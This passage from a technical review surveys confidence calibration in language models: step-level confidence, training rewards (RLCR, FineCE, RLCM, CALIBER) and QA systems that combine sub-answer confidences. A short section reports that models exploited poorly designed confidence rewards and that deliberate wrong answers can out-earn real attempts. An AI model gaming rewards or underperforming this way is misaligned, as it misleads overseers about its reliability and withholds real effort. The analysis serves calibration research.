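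Across all their tests, models were too confident on hard questions and often not confident enough on easy ones. This hard-easy effect complicates any before-and-after comparison. If tuning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75% and its stated confidence stays at 90%, its overconfidence falls from 30 to 15 percentage points. Mei and colleagues similarly point out that high accuracy on easy tests hides the overconfidence of reasoning models, which mostly state 90% to 100% confidence.

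### Does any of this reach intermediate steps?

Few comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning measure confidence within a solution, and the closest ones lack labels for whether each step is correct. Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces at eleven points and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. Calibration generally improved along the trace in reasoning models but not in their instruction-tuned counterparts. Wang and colleagues also forced early answers and applied their probes at several points. Both studies scored confidence against the correctness of the interim answer. Gani and colleagues compared individual steps before and after training on reasoning traces, but they compared the steps' wording with the model's internal confidence and did not assess whether the steps were correct.

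*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) measures a model's confidence in the intermediate numbers it computes. It calculates the entropy at each number and converts the highest value, which marks the least certain number, into a confidence between 0 and 1. After ordinary supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, this confidence exceeded 0.5 in 24% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions and 20% of its right ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shares were 12% and 13%. The measure was therefore almost useless for telling right solutions from wrong ones. However, the paper sorts solutions only by their final answers. It also compares two training recipes without giving figures from before tuning, so the signal may have been just as weak in the base models.

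*Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) reports a more favorable result. In a small model trained with reinforcement learning, average token log-probabilities ranked steps much as a process reward model did, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality. However, nDCG is high for almost any order when most items have similar scores, so this is weaker evidence than 0.90 suggests. The result also compares one model's scores with another's and does not measure calibration.

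The studies with real step labels, however, don't compare models before and after tuning. Ishii and colleagues, for example, tested only tuned models. Phi-4's very poor scores for verbalized confidence on triplets show how overconfident a tuned model can be about its facts, but without results for the base version, we can't tell how much of that overconfidence came from tuning.

Final-answer results are most likely to apply to leaves that a model answers in separate calls, because the model receives each leaf as a complete question. If the leaves are about as hard as the test questions and the confidence comes from the same signal, there is little reason to expect fine-tuning to have a different effect. The effect on the root could be large. In the theory section's five-leaf example, the root's confidence of 0.37 is close to its true chance of being correct. Tuning that raised the confidence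 in each leaf from 0.82 to 0.95 would raise the root's confidence to 0.77.

Calibration on intermediate steps is harder to predict. A step is usually easier than the whole problem, so the hard-easy effect should make the model less overconfident, or even underconfident. A model can also often foresee its next step, which should help a base model's calibration, by Nakkiran and colleagues' argument. But each step follows the model's own earlier work, and if that work contains an error, the text may differ from the text on which pretraining made the model calibrated.

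A direct test would give the base and tuned versions of one model the same human-labeled steps, such as those in PRM800K, and compare their signed gaps (mean confidence minus the share of correct steps). That share would be the same for both versions, so any difference between the gaps would come from confidence. Each version should also rate steps it wrote itself, grouped by difficulty, because a test on other models' steps would miss overconfidence in its own.

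## Training experiments that target confidence during a solution

Rewarding only correct answers does not train a model to report doubt, but a trainer can add a reward based on the model's confidence. Most such methods train only the confidence that a model states after its answer. A few train confidence at points within the solution or before any reasoning.

### How a Brier penalty makes honest confidence pay

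*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a widely used method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $c$. Its reward is

$$R = z - (z-c)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, used here as a penalty.

The same penalty works for a step, given a label for the step. Suppose a step is right 60% of the time. The expected penalty is

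$$0.6(1-c)^2 + 0.4c^2 = 0.24 + (c-0.6)^2$$

| Reported confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.360 | **0.240** |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.363 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |

The model can't avoid the 0.24, but the rest of the expected penalty is zero if it reports 0.6. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between $z$ and $c$, its expected value would be $0.6 - 0.2c$, and the model would do best by always claiming certainty.

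As with the scores of process reward models, the best confidence to report depends on what the labels record. If the trainer sets the label $z$ by whether the final answer is correct, and solutions containing a given step reach the correct answer 45% of the time, the best confidence to report is 0.45, even if the model was prompted to judge whether the step is correct.

The reward must also favor correct answers. A model that is right with probability $p$ and reports that confidence receives $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, so raising $p$ always increases its average reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the logarithmic score, which is also proper, does not guarantee this. At $p = 0.6$, an attempt with an honestly reported confidence would receive 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would receive 0.

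The Brier penalty can have the same problem if its weight is too high. Doubling its weight makes deliberate failure earn more reward than a real attempt on every problem that the model solves less than half the time. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Under poorly designed rewards, models exploited the confidence term and lost accuracy mainly on harder questions.

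### Learning from sampled continuations

Han and colleagues trained models to give a confidence at any point in a solution. Their method, FineCE, labels each point with the model's success rate when it continues from there. For each training question, the model writes 30 answers. The researchers cut these short, group similar fragments, and sample 30 continuations from a representative of each group. If 27 of the 30 reach the right answer, the fragment gets the label 0.9. They repeat this at later cuts, and label complete answers 1 if correct and 0 if not. They then train the model to write these labels as text, using supervised fine-tuning.

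This training doesn't necessarily make the written number calibrated. Suppose the model can't tell a set of complete answers apart, and 60% of them are right. Then 60% of their training labels are "1.0" and the rest are "0.0", so the model's most likely output is "1.0" rather than "0.6". This problem should be smaller for partial solutions, because their labels are already averages.

The table gives results on GSM8K, scored against the final answer. Each cell has ECE first and AUROC second.

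| Model | Question only | After first paragraph | Before last paragraph | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.089 / 0.67 | 0.093 / 0.74 | 0.084 / 0.78 | 0.051 / 0.78 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.135 / 0.76 | 0.157 / 0.66 | 0.173 / 0.69 | 0.127 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.114 / 0.72 | 0.141 / 0.67 | 0.144 / 0.65 | 0.102 / 0.75 |

The closest baseline without this training comes from prompting for a confidence at each step, which gave an ECE of 0.24 to 0.27 after the first paragraph. FineCE clearly improves on that. But for two of the three models, confidence was worse partway through the solution than from the question alone, although it would be expected to become more informative as the solution develops. Those models may have learned mostly how hard a question is, and little about whether the steps already written are correct.

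Han and colleagues also use later text to correct earlier confidences. A success probability should equal the average of the success probabilities one step later, so they sample continuations and combine the current confidence with the confidences in those continuations. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, this reduced the first-paragraph ECE of Llama2-7B from 0.153 to 0.126 but required extra sampling.

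The appendix of the FineCE paper shows large accuracy losses on GSM8K for two models, although the paper says the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. Llama3.1-8B fell from 72.8% to 61.7% and Qwen2.5-7B from 83.6% to 73.4%, while Llama2-13B rose from 31.0% to 33.6%. Averaged over all six datasets, the first two models lost two to three points.

Labels from a different model worked nearly as well when the two models were about equally accurate. They transferred poorly between Qwen2-7B and Llama2-7B on GSM8K, where the models' accuracies differ a lot. This is expected, since the labels estimate a model's probability of success.

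### Rewarding a margin between good and bad points

Wang and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a confidence margin (RLCM). They cut a reasoning trace at several points, make the model answer immediately, and sample four such answers at each point. A probe predicts the share that are right. The reward for the trace is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,\bigl(\bar C_{\text{good}} - \bar C_{\text{bad}}\bigr)$$

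where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 or −1. The two averages are the probe's mean confidence at points where at least half of the forced answers are right and at points where fewer are. If a trace has no points of one kind, that average counts as zero.

The target here is whether the model could answer correctly at this point in the solution. A sound but half-finished derivation may score zero, even if it would almost certainly succeed given more time. The target therefore differs from both local correctness and the success probability that Han and colleagues estimate.

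Widening the margin between two confidences also doesn't necessarily calibrate them. Suppose forced answers are right 75% of the time at one point and 25% at another. Calibrated confidences of 0.75 and 0.25 have a margin of 0.50. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.45 have the same margin, though both are 0.20 too high. Confidences of 1 and 0 have a margin of 1.00, so they receive a higher reward than the calibrated pair.

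Calibration in RLCM has to come from the probe's training, which uses cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule. Training uses the probe's errors to adjust only the probe and the margin reward to adjust only the main model. The main model can then increase its reward by reasoning so that the probe can more easily distinguish good points from bad ones.

Wang and colleagues started from the same distilled Qwen model they used in their GRPO experiment. The table compares RLCM and their own run of RLCR with the GRPO results from the previous section.

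| Test | Accuracy, GRPO → RLCM | ECE before training | ECE, GRPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RLCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five mathematics tests | 62.1% → 61.8% | 0.101 | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.091 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.3% → 36.0% | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.321 | 0.123 |
| AMC | 79.8% → 78.5% | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 38.0% → 38.9% | 0.182 | 0.130 | 0.218 | 0.051 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.0% → 37.1% | 0.263 | 0.054 | 0.517 | 0.044 |

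RLCM improves calibration over GRPO on most tests with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers cut the traces short, forced an answer, and scored confidence against that answer, RLCM also had the lowest ECE at nearly every length.

Some of this advantage may come from a better-trained probe. The probes for the original model and for GRPO were trained on 640 traces from 80 problems, while RLCM's probe was trained throughout 600 training steps. Wang and colleagues didn't test GRPO with a probe trained like RLCM's and no confidence reward. That test would separate the effect of the probe's training from the effect of the reward.

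Their ablation does use the same kind of probe for every version. On AIME 2025, a Brier penalty on the final confidence alone gave an ECE of 0.317. Applying the penalty at intermediate points reduced this to 0.171, and replacing it with the margin reduced it to 0.123. On AIME 2024, the three figures were 0.224, 0.064 and 0.061. Most of the improvement therefore came from training confidence at intermediate points, and the rest from using the margin instead of the Brier penalty.

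### Separate confidences before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) has the model state one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it answers. The first should estimate the model's chance of solving the problem, and the second the chance that this answer is right. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the first confidence has a target of 0.75 in all eight. The second has a target of 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. For each confidence, the model receives a reward of 1 minus the squared error, in addition to rewards for answering correctly and following the format.

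The choice of target matters most for the second confidence, where a target of 0.75 would teach the model to give right and wrong answers the same score. For the first confidence, the model can't know in advance which attempts will succeed, so 0.75 would still be the best report if the target were each attempt's own outcome. Training on individual outcomes would only make the signal noisier.

All eight attempts share the same target for the first confidence, so if the model gives similar numbers each time, the rewards barely differ and GRPO provides little training signal. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together, the early confidences collapsed to a few values. They therefore trained the first confidence alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 in a 30-billion-parameter one.

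The table gives ECE for the second confidence. Training used problems like those in BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems with numerical answers. The other tests cover graduate-level science (GPQA) and factual questions.

| Test | 7B: before | 7B: RLCR | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: before | 30B: RLCR | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
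| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Accuracy on BigMathDigits was lower than with training on correct answers alone, by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. The BigMathDigits ECEs are probably somewhat too low for every trained method, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which checkpoint to report.

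Swapping the two targets made ECE worse on all three unfamiliar tests at both model sizes. For the 7B model on SimpleQA, for example, ECE rose from 0.296 to 0.529. On BigMathDigits, the swap made ECE worse only for the larger model.

Finlay and colleagues don't report the calibration of the *first* confidence, the one given before the answer. A comparison method that states confidence only before reasoning gives some reason to doubt it. In the 30B model, this method had an ECE of 0.023 on BigMathDigits but an AUROC of 0.51, so it must have given nearly every problem the same confidence. In the 7B version of CALIBER, reasoning raised confidence on unfamiliar tests by an average of only 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by only 3.6 when the answer was wrong.

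### Habitual confidence values

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and mostly used the same few high values whether they were right or wrong. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR lowered ECE but didn't improve AUROC. The model had moved between a few common values without learning to give the lower ones to the answers more likely to be wrong.

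The paper gives a mathematical reason for this. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected gradient on that value's score is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $u_i$ is the value's expected reward and $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the values the model might state. Take the step that is right 60% of the time, and suppose the model says 0.95 in 98% of cases and 0.60 in the other 2%. The push toward 0.60 is then 0.02 × 0.120 = 0.0024. If the model said each value half the time, the push would be 0.031, about thirteen times as strong. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that 0.60 never appears is 85%, and then training has nothing to compare 0.95 with.

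The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses per question and sets each response's confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's own correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3, so the average over all responses is still 0.6. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model trains on the full range of confidence levels. It learns confidence from all of these responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

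Starting RLCR from this model reduced average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics tests and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight unfamiliar ones. AUROC and accuracy rose slightly, and ECE also fell with all four other reinforcement learning methods tested. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered ECE too, but it reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61 on the unfamiliar tests.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also finds that trained models keep to a few confidence values, and argues that no change to the reward can fix this. Its method, CREDO, obtains a confidence value without sampling a number as text, so the calibration loss can adjust the model directly.

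These experiments concern confidence in final answers. The confidence a model states for each step could have the same problem, because if the model almost always writes 0.95 beside a step, training has few lower values to reinforce.

### Does training on answers improve confidence in steps?

The training experiments differ in what they scored confidence against, and only one used labels for individual steps.

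| Experiment | What the model learned to predict | What the researchers scored it against |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Success probability from this point | Final answer |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether an immediate answer would be right | Forced answers and final answers |
| Finlay and colleagues | Chance of solving the problem, then correctness of the answer | Final answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Final answer, from combined step confidences | Final answer and local correctness of each step |

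Wu and colleagues, whose product and minimum rules appeared in the theory section, had Qwen3-4B reason privately and then write out a solution with a confidence for each step. They applied the Brier reward to the combined confidence. GPT-5 judged the individual steps on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The ECEs below are a smoothed version that needs no groups.

| Version | Answer accuracy | Answer ECE | Step ECE | Step AUROC |
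|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.456 | 0.617 |
| Trained with the product | 38.5% | 0.166 | 0.311 | 0.741 |
| Trained with the minimum | 38.4% | 0.220 | 0.258 | 0.788 |

Training on final answers improved step confidence, but the version with better calibrated answers had worse calibrated steps. This fits the theory section's ten-step example, in which the product is low although every step has a confidence of 80%. The minimum is low only if at least one step has low confidence. Neither version reduced accuracy compared with training on correctness alone, which reached 36.1%.

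The step confidences were still far from calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a step ECE of only 0.130 without this training, mostly because 89% of its steps were correct. Its AUROC was 0.719, lower than that of both trained versions of the much smaller model.

These step labels probably somewhat favor training on final answers. GPT-5 had access to the correct final answer while judging, which may have made it grade steps in failed solutions more harshly. The model also wrote the steps after its private reasoning, so it had usually already reached an answer when it rated them.

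Wu and colleagues also found that the critic, a part of their training setup that predicts success after every token, was well calibrated for final answers, with an ECE of 0.061. Within a solution, its estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained a model to give one confidence for its reasoning as a whole and another for its answer. They added to RLCR's reward a penalty for any gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and a penalty for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. A language model then judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. RL-ARC improved the calibration of reasoning confidence much more than answer-only RLCR did, which suggests that training answer confidence alone does little to calibrate reasoning confidence. However, the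 judge rated whole chains of reasoning, so the experiment did not measure calibration on single steps.

RL-ARC's reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. With the weights Lee and Lee used, a model that is right 60% of the time does best by reporting about 0.57 for the answer and 0.46 for the reasoning. The reward therefore encourages some underconfidence, which would help where a model is still overconfident.

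### Unfamiliar tasks

Better calibration of final answers often carries over to new kinds of questions, but the improvement can come from lowering confidence on all answers. On GPQA, CALIBER reduced the 7B model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093, while AUROC stayed at 0.58. The model's confidence fell without becoming better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model improved on both measures, with AUROC rising from 0.63 to 0.73.

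As a check, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the trained model's confidences among its answers, which removed any link between a confidence and its answer. On six unfamiliar tests with Qwen2.5-7B, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, so even the shuffled confidences did about as well as RLCR's (0.20). Most of the low ECE on those tests came from having a sensible overall range of confidence.

Calibration transfers least well to tasks where the model is rarely correct. Wu and colleagues trained a version that gives one confidence score per answer, using only mathematics problems, and tested it on SimpleQA. ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence must still have been around 50%.

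The same method can also transfer very differently between studies. RLCR's ECE on GPQA was 0.13 to 0.15 in Finlay and colleagues' experiments but 0.517 in Wang and colleagues'. The model's accuracy on this four-option test also fell to 17% in Wang and colleagues' run, below the 25% expected from guessing, so something other than calibration probably went wrong.

There is much less evidence on whether confidence during a solution transfers to new tasks. Han and colleagues report that FineCE gave useful confidences for partial answers on OpenBookQA, a science test left out of training. On 300 open-ended questions, its confidences had an ECE of 0.66 against GPT-4's ratings of the answers. None of these experiments compared trained step confidences with step labels outside mathematics.

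## Question-answering systems that combine the confidence of sub-answers

Some question-answering systems use confidence in sub-answers to decide which sub-answer to trust, whether to split a question further, or which of several complete answers to return. These systems were designed mainly to answer more questions correctly, so their papers report how often the final answer is right but little about calibration.

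*Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) reported an early result on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. One model split each question in two, a second answered the sub-questions, and a third combined the results into a final answer. Final answers were better when the second model was more confident in its sub-answers, on all three versions of the test set.

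The third model never saw those confidences, so they predicted its success without affecting it. Wrong sub-answers may have spoiled the final answers, or hard questions may have lowered both confidence and accuracy. One result in the paper supports the second explanation. When Perez and colleagues used a much weaker model to answer the sub-questions, the final F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) fell only from 80.1 to 79.9. The sub-answers still mattered, since random ones removed the whole benefit of splitting the questions and lowered the score to 76.9.

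A sub-answer that warrants high confidence can also lead to a wrong answer to the root question. When asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, the system looked up an English footballer named Terry Richardson, born in 1999, and chose Morton, born in 1970. The question probably meant the photographer Terry Richardson, who was born in 1965.

### Probabilistic tree-of-thought

*Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes ProbTree, a system in which GPT-3 first writes a tree of sub-questions. ProbTree then works from the leaves to the root, using confidence to choose an answer at every node.

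At each leaf the model answers twice, once from memory and once from retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Each time it writes a short explanation that ends in an answer. The score of the answer is the average log-probability of the $n$ tokens in the explanation:

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p(x_j)$$

A score of 0 would mean the model was certain of every token. Exponentiating the score gives the geometric-mean token probability from the first section, so −0.05 corresponds to about 0.95. The system passes the higher-scoring answer and its score up the tree.

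A node with $k$ children has a third candidate, which the model derives from the children's questions and answers. Its score is

$$s = \frac{1}{k+2}\Bigl(d + \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + e\Bigr)$$

where $s_i$ are the children's scores and $e$ is the score of the new explanation. The decomposition score $d$ is the average log-probability of the tokens with which the model wrote the sub-questions, and it stands for confidence in the split itself. This aggregation rule is a mean of logarithms, so strong children can hide a weak one.

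#### One question through the tree

One of the paper's examples asks when the religious order that founded Harvard College arrived in the region served by the newspaper *Rainbow Times*. The tree below and the disagreements over Harvard's founder and the date come from the paper. The scores and the remaining wrong candidates are invented. Bold marks the answer passed up the tree.

| Question | From memory | From retrieved text | From sub-answers |
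|---|---|---|---|
| A. Who founded Harvard College? | **Massachusetts General Court, −0.08** | John Harvard, −0.15 | – |
| B. Which religious order was A part of? | **Puritan, −0.10** | Puritan, −0.12 | – |
| C. Which religious order founded Harvard College? (uses A and B) | Puritan, −0.14 | Puritan, −0.16 | **Puritan, −0.07** |
| D. Which region does the *Rainbow Times* serve? | Midwest, −0.20 | **New England, −0.05** | – |
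| E. When did C arrive in D? | 1620, −0.14 | **1630, −0.09** | – |
| Root (uses C, D and E) | 1620, −0.18 | 1620, −0.12 | **1630, −0.06** |

With a decomposition score of −0.07 and an explanation score of −0.02, the root's winning score is (−0.07 − 0.07 − 0.05 − 0.09 − 0.02)/5 = −0.06. The root correctly answers 1630.

Now suppose the model is more confident in its memory of 1620, with a score of −0.05 (a probability of 0.95) instead of −0.14 (0.87). Leaf E now passes 1620 up the tree, and the root repeats it. The root's score becomes (−0.07 − 0.07 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.02)/5 = −0.052. Its confidence has risen slightly, although its answer has changed from right to wrong.

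A leaf's confidence can also change the root's answer, even when the leaf's own answer stays the same. The paper gives root scores for the question of who Philip III of Navarre's father-in-law was. The two sub-answers led to Louis X of France, which is correct, with a score of −0.033. Retrieved text led to Charles III of Navarre, with a score of −0.101. Each leaf has a weight of one quarter, so the root would have switched to Charles III if one leaf's score had been more than 0.272 lower, a drop from 0.97 to below 0.74 in the leaf's typical token probability. Conversely, an overconfident leaf makes it harder for retrieved text to correct a bad sub-answer.

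#### Results from 2023

The table gives F1 on 500 questions from each of three datasets. IRCoT, a leading method at the time, alternates between reasoning and retrieval.

| Version | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | 60.2 | 34.2 | 63.8 |
| ProbTree | 64.1 | 41.5 | 71.8 |
| Random choice among the candidates | 53.2 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
| Most common of 15 sampled answers | 63.0 | 40.7 | 70.1 |
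| No answers from memory | 63.6 | 38.4 | 70.4 |
| No answers from sub-answers | 63.9 | 34.8 | 65.1 |
| No decomposition score | 63.9 | 41.3 | 71.6 |

On HotpotQA, ProbTree also had a Google search result for each leaf. Without it, its F1 was 62.6.

Choosing answers at random instead of by confidence lowers performance by 11 to 20 points, but this overstates what the confidence scores contribute, because a random choice often picks answers from memory alone, which are poor. A fairer comparison is with the version that leaves out memory answers, where each leaf has only one candidate and confidence isn't needed to choose. Using confidence to decide between memory and retrieval improves on that version by 0.5, 3.1 and 1.4 points. Counting votes among 15 samples does nearly as well as using the confidence scores but takes much more computation.

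Cao and colleagues also read 150 answers marked wrong. Of these, 85 weren't really the system's errors, because the answer was right but worded differently or the dataset was wrong. Of the 65 genuine errors, 16 (about a quarter) occurred because a correct candidate had a lower confidence score than a wrong one.

Before building the system, they compared several confidence signals by sampling five answers per question and keeping the one with the highest confidence under each signal. On HotpotQA, selecting by the explanation's log-probability gave an F1 of 47.8, compared with 44.5 for verbalized confidence, 43.7 for the log-probability of the answer's own tokens, and 47.1 with no selection. F1 in this test depends only on which of the five answers ranks first, although they treat a higher score as a sign of better calibration.

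The ProbTree paper's figures allow a rough estimate of calibration. The average score on those 500 questions was −0.142, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.87. As an estimate of the chance of being right, that is almost 0.4 too high, given an F1 of about 48. The scores still carried some information, averaging −0.109 for fully correct answers and −0.176 for completely wrong ones. ProbTree never uses them as probabilities of being right, so the inflation doesn't necessarily hurt it. But presenting the root's score as such a probability would badly mislead an overseer.

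### Splitting only when confidence is low

A system can also use confidence to decide whether to split a question, as *PruneRAG* (Jiao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does. At each node in its tree of questions, the system retrieves five documents and the model tries to answer from them. If the geometric-mean probability of the answer's tokens is at least 0.95, the system keeps the answer and the node becomes a leaf. Otherwise the model splits the question in two or, if it can't, searches for the people and things the question names.

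PruneRAG has no rule for combining confidence scores. Once a leaf passes the threshold, its parent doesn't receive the score, so scores of 0.95 and 0.999 have the same effect on the parent's answer. The model combines the children's answers and evidence as text.

With the open model Qwen3-8B, PruneRAG reached an F1 of 63.6 on HotpotQA, 44.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 25.6 on MuSiQue, about six points above the best competing method on each. Removing the confidence check lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 56.6% to 53.4% on HotpotQA, from 41.2% to 39.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 17.6% to 16.2% on MuSiQue. With 500 questions per dataset, that is 16, 8 and 7 fewer correct answers, so the evidence that the check helps is only moderate.

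The check also seems to reject few answers, since removing it reduced the number of retrievals by only about 0.1 per question. Most decisions to stop or continue probably came from the model's separate judgment of whether the documents were sufficient. The main results use the threshold that scored best in a sweep on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, apparently on the same questions as the main results. This makes the reported gain somewhat optimistic, for the reasons given in the theory section.

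ProbTree did badly in Jiao and colleagues' tests. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, its F1 was 26.4, compared with 55.6 for a single retrieval. Using a different retriever raised ProbTree's F1 to 40.3 but hardly changed the single-retrieval score, so the poor result may be due to something in the implementation rather than a failure of log-probability scores on newer models.

#### The cost of splitting everything

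*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, BG and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly why a system might want such a threshold. In the paper, BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answered questions about images. If its confidence in the first answer was below a threshold, a model wrote one sub-question, and BLIP-2 answered it and then answered the original question again.

On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the larger BLIP-2 was wrong 47% of the time. When shown a sub-question that it had written and answered itself, it corrected 14% of its wrong answers but changed 26% of its right answers to wrong ones. Splitting every question this way would therefore lower accuracy by about seven points. Splitting only the quarter of questions on which the model was least confident raised accuracy by 1.9 points. Confidence thus helped to identify the questions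 worth splitting, although 1.9 points is again the gain at the best threshold.

Their largest gains don't support the same conclusion. On a set of radiology questions, accuracy rose by 25 points from a base of 5%, but the best threshold sent 99% of the questions for a second try, so confidence hardly selected among them. On another test, sub-questions from a very small language model raised accuracy by 22 points, again with 99% of questions split, although many of the small models' sub-questions were gibberish. More accurate final answers therefore don't show that the sub-questions were sensible, let alone that confidence in the sub-answers was calibrated.

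### Carrying several candidates upward

ProbTree and PruneRAG pass one answer up from each node. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BeamAggR*, pass up several, each with a probability. The model answers each leaf in four ways: directly from memory, from background knowledge it writes out first, from Wikipedia, and from a web search. A softmax turns the number of votes $f_i$ for each answer into a probability:

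$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/\tau}}$$

The result depends on the temperature $\tau$ as well as on the votes. A three-to-one vote gives 0.88 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.73 at $\tau = 2$.

The parent node tries every combination of its children's leading candidates. It gives each combination $q$ the product of the candidates' probabilities, answers the question once for each combination, and adds up the results:

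$$P(y) = \sum_q P(y \mid q)\,P(q)$$

Keeping several candidate answers can help, as in the question of whether Tarantino or Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. Suppose a model gives 1994 a probability of 1 for Tarantino's first win. For Kurosawa's, it gives 1996 a probability of 0.4, and 1951 and 1980 a probability of 0.3 each. A system that keeps only the most probable date for each director uses 1996 for Kurosawa and answers Tarantino. BeamAggR adds the probabilities of the two earlier dates and answers Kurosawa with a probability of 0.6.

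The calibration of the leaves can change the root's answer even if the candidates stay in the same order. Dividing $\tau$ by three cubes the probabilities before they are rescaled to sum to 1. The three dates then get 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23, and the root's answer switches to Tarantino. Multiplying the children's probabilities also assumes that their errors are independent, which is doubtful when one model answers all the sub-questions.

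With GPT-3.5-turbo, BeamAggR improved on ProbTree by 2.5 to 8.2 points of F1 across four datasets. Chu and colleagues also replaced the confidence signal in three ways:

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| BeamAggR | 71.6 | 36.9 |
| Only the best candidate kept | 70.1 | 36.2 |
| Equal weights for all candidates | 67.8 | 35.4 |
| Log-probabilities instead of votes | 65.9 | 30.9 |

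The middle two rows come close to a recalibration experiment. Keeping only the best candidate roughly treats the leaves as extremely overconfident, with all the probability on their first choice, while equal weights treat them as extremely underconfident. Neither lowered scores drastically. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, overconfidence lowered the score by 1.5 points and underconfidence by 3.8. The differences on MuSiQue are small for a test of 500 questions.

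The last row is harder to interpret. The log-probability version could use only one source of knowledge at a time, so the loss may come from the missing sources rather than the confidence signal. Chu and colleagues also found that uncertainty, measured by entropy, fell from the leaves to the root, which they take as a sign that the system filters out errors. Entropy would also fall if the system were becoming confident in wrong answers, so testing their interpretation requires comparing entropy with accuracy at each level.

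### Weighting whole chains

*CER* (Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), short for confidence-enhanced reasoning, has the model solve a problem ten times instead of building a tree. The final answer is chosen by a weighted vote, in which each solution's weight depends on confidence in its intermediate answers. These intermediate answers are numbers in mathematics and proper nouns in factual questions.

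The confidence $c_j$ in an intermediate answer is the product of its token probabilities. The weight of a chain with $n$ intermediate answers is an average in which later answers count more:

$$w = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} j}$$

For a chain with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95, the weight is (0.9 + 1.2 + 2.85)/6 = 0.825. The system adds up the weights of all chains that reach the same answer. If two chains reach 120 with weights of 0.45 and 0.40, and one reaches 125 with a weight of 0.92, the system chooses 125 because 0.92 is greater than the combined 0.85.

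With Llama-3.1-8B, CER averaged 72.1% on three mathematics datasets, compared with 69.4% for ordinary majority voting. On two sets of factual questions, CER averaged 40.2% and voting 36.2%. The improvement in mathematics was larger with OLMo-2-7B, from 59.8% to 65.1%. For Mistral-7B on MATH, the paper gives 24.0% in one table and 18.0% in another, apparently for the same method, so it is unclear whether CER did better than majority voting, which got 20.4%.

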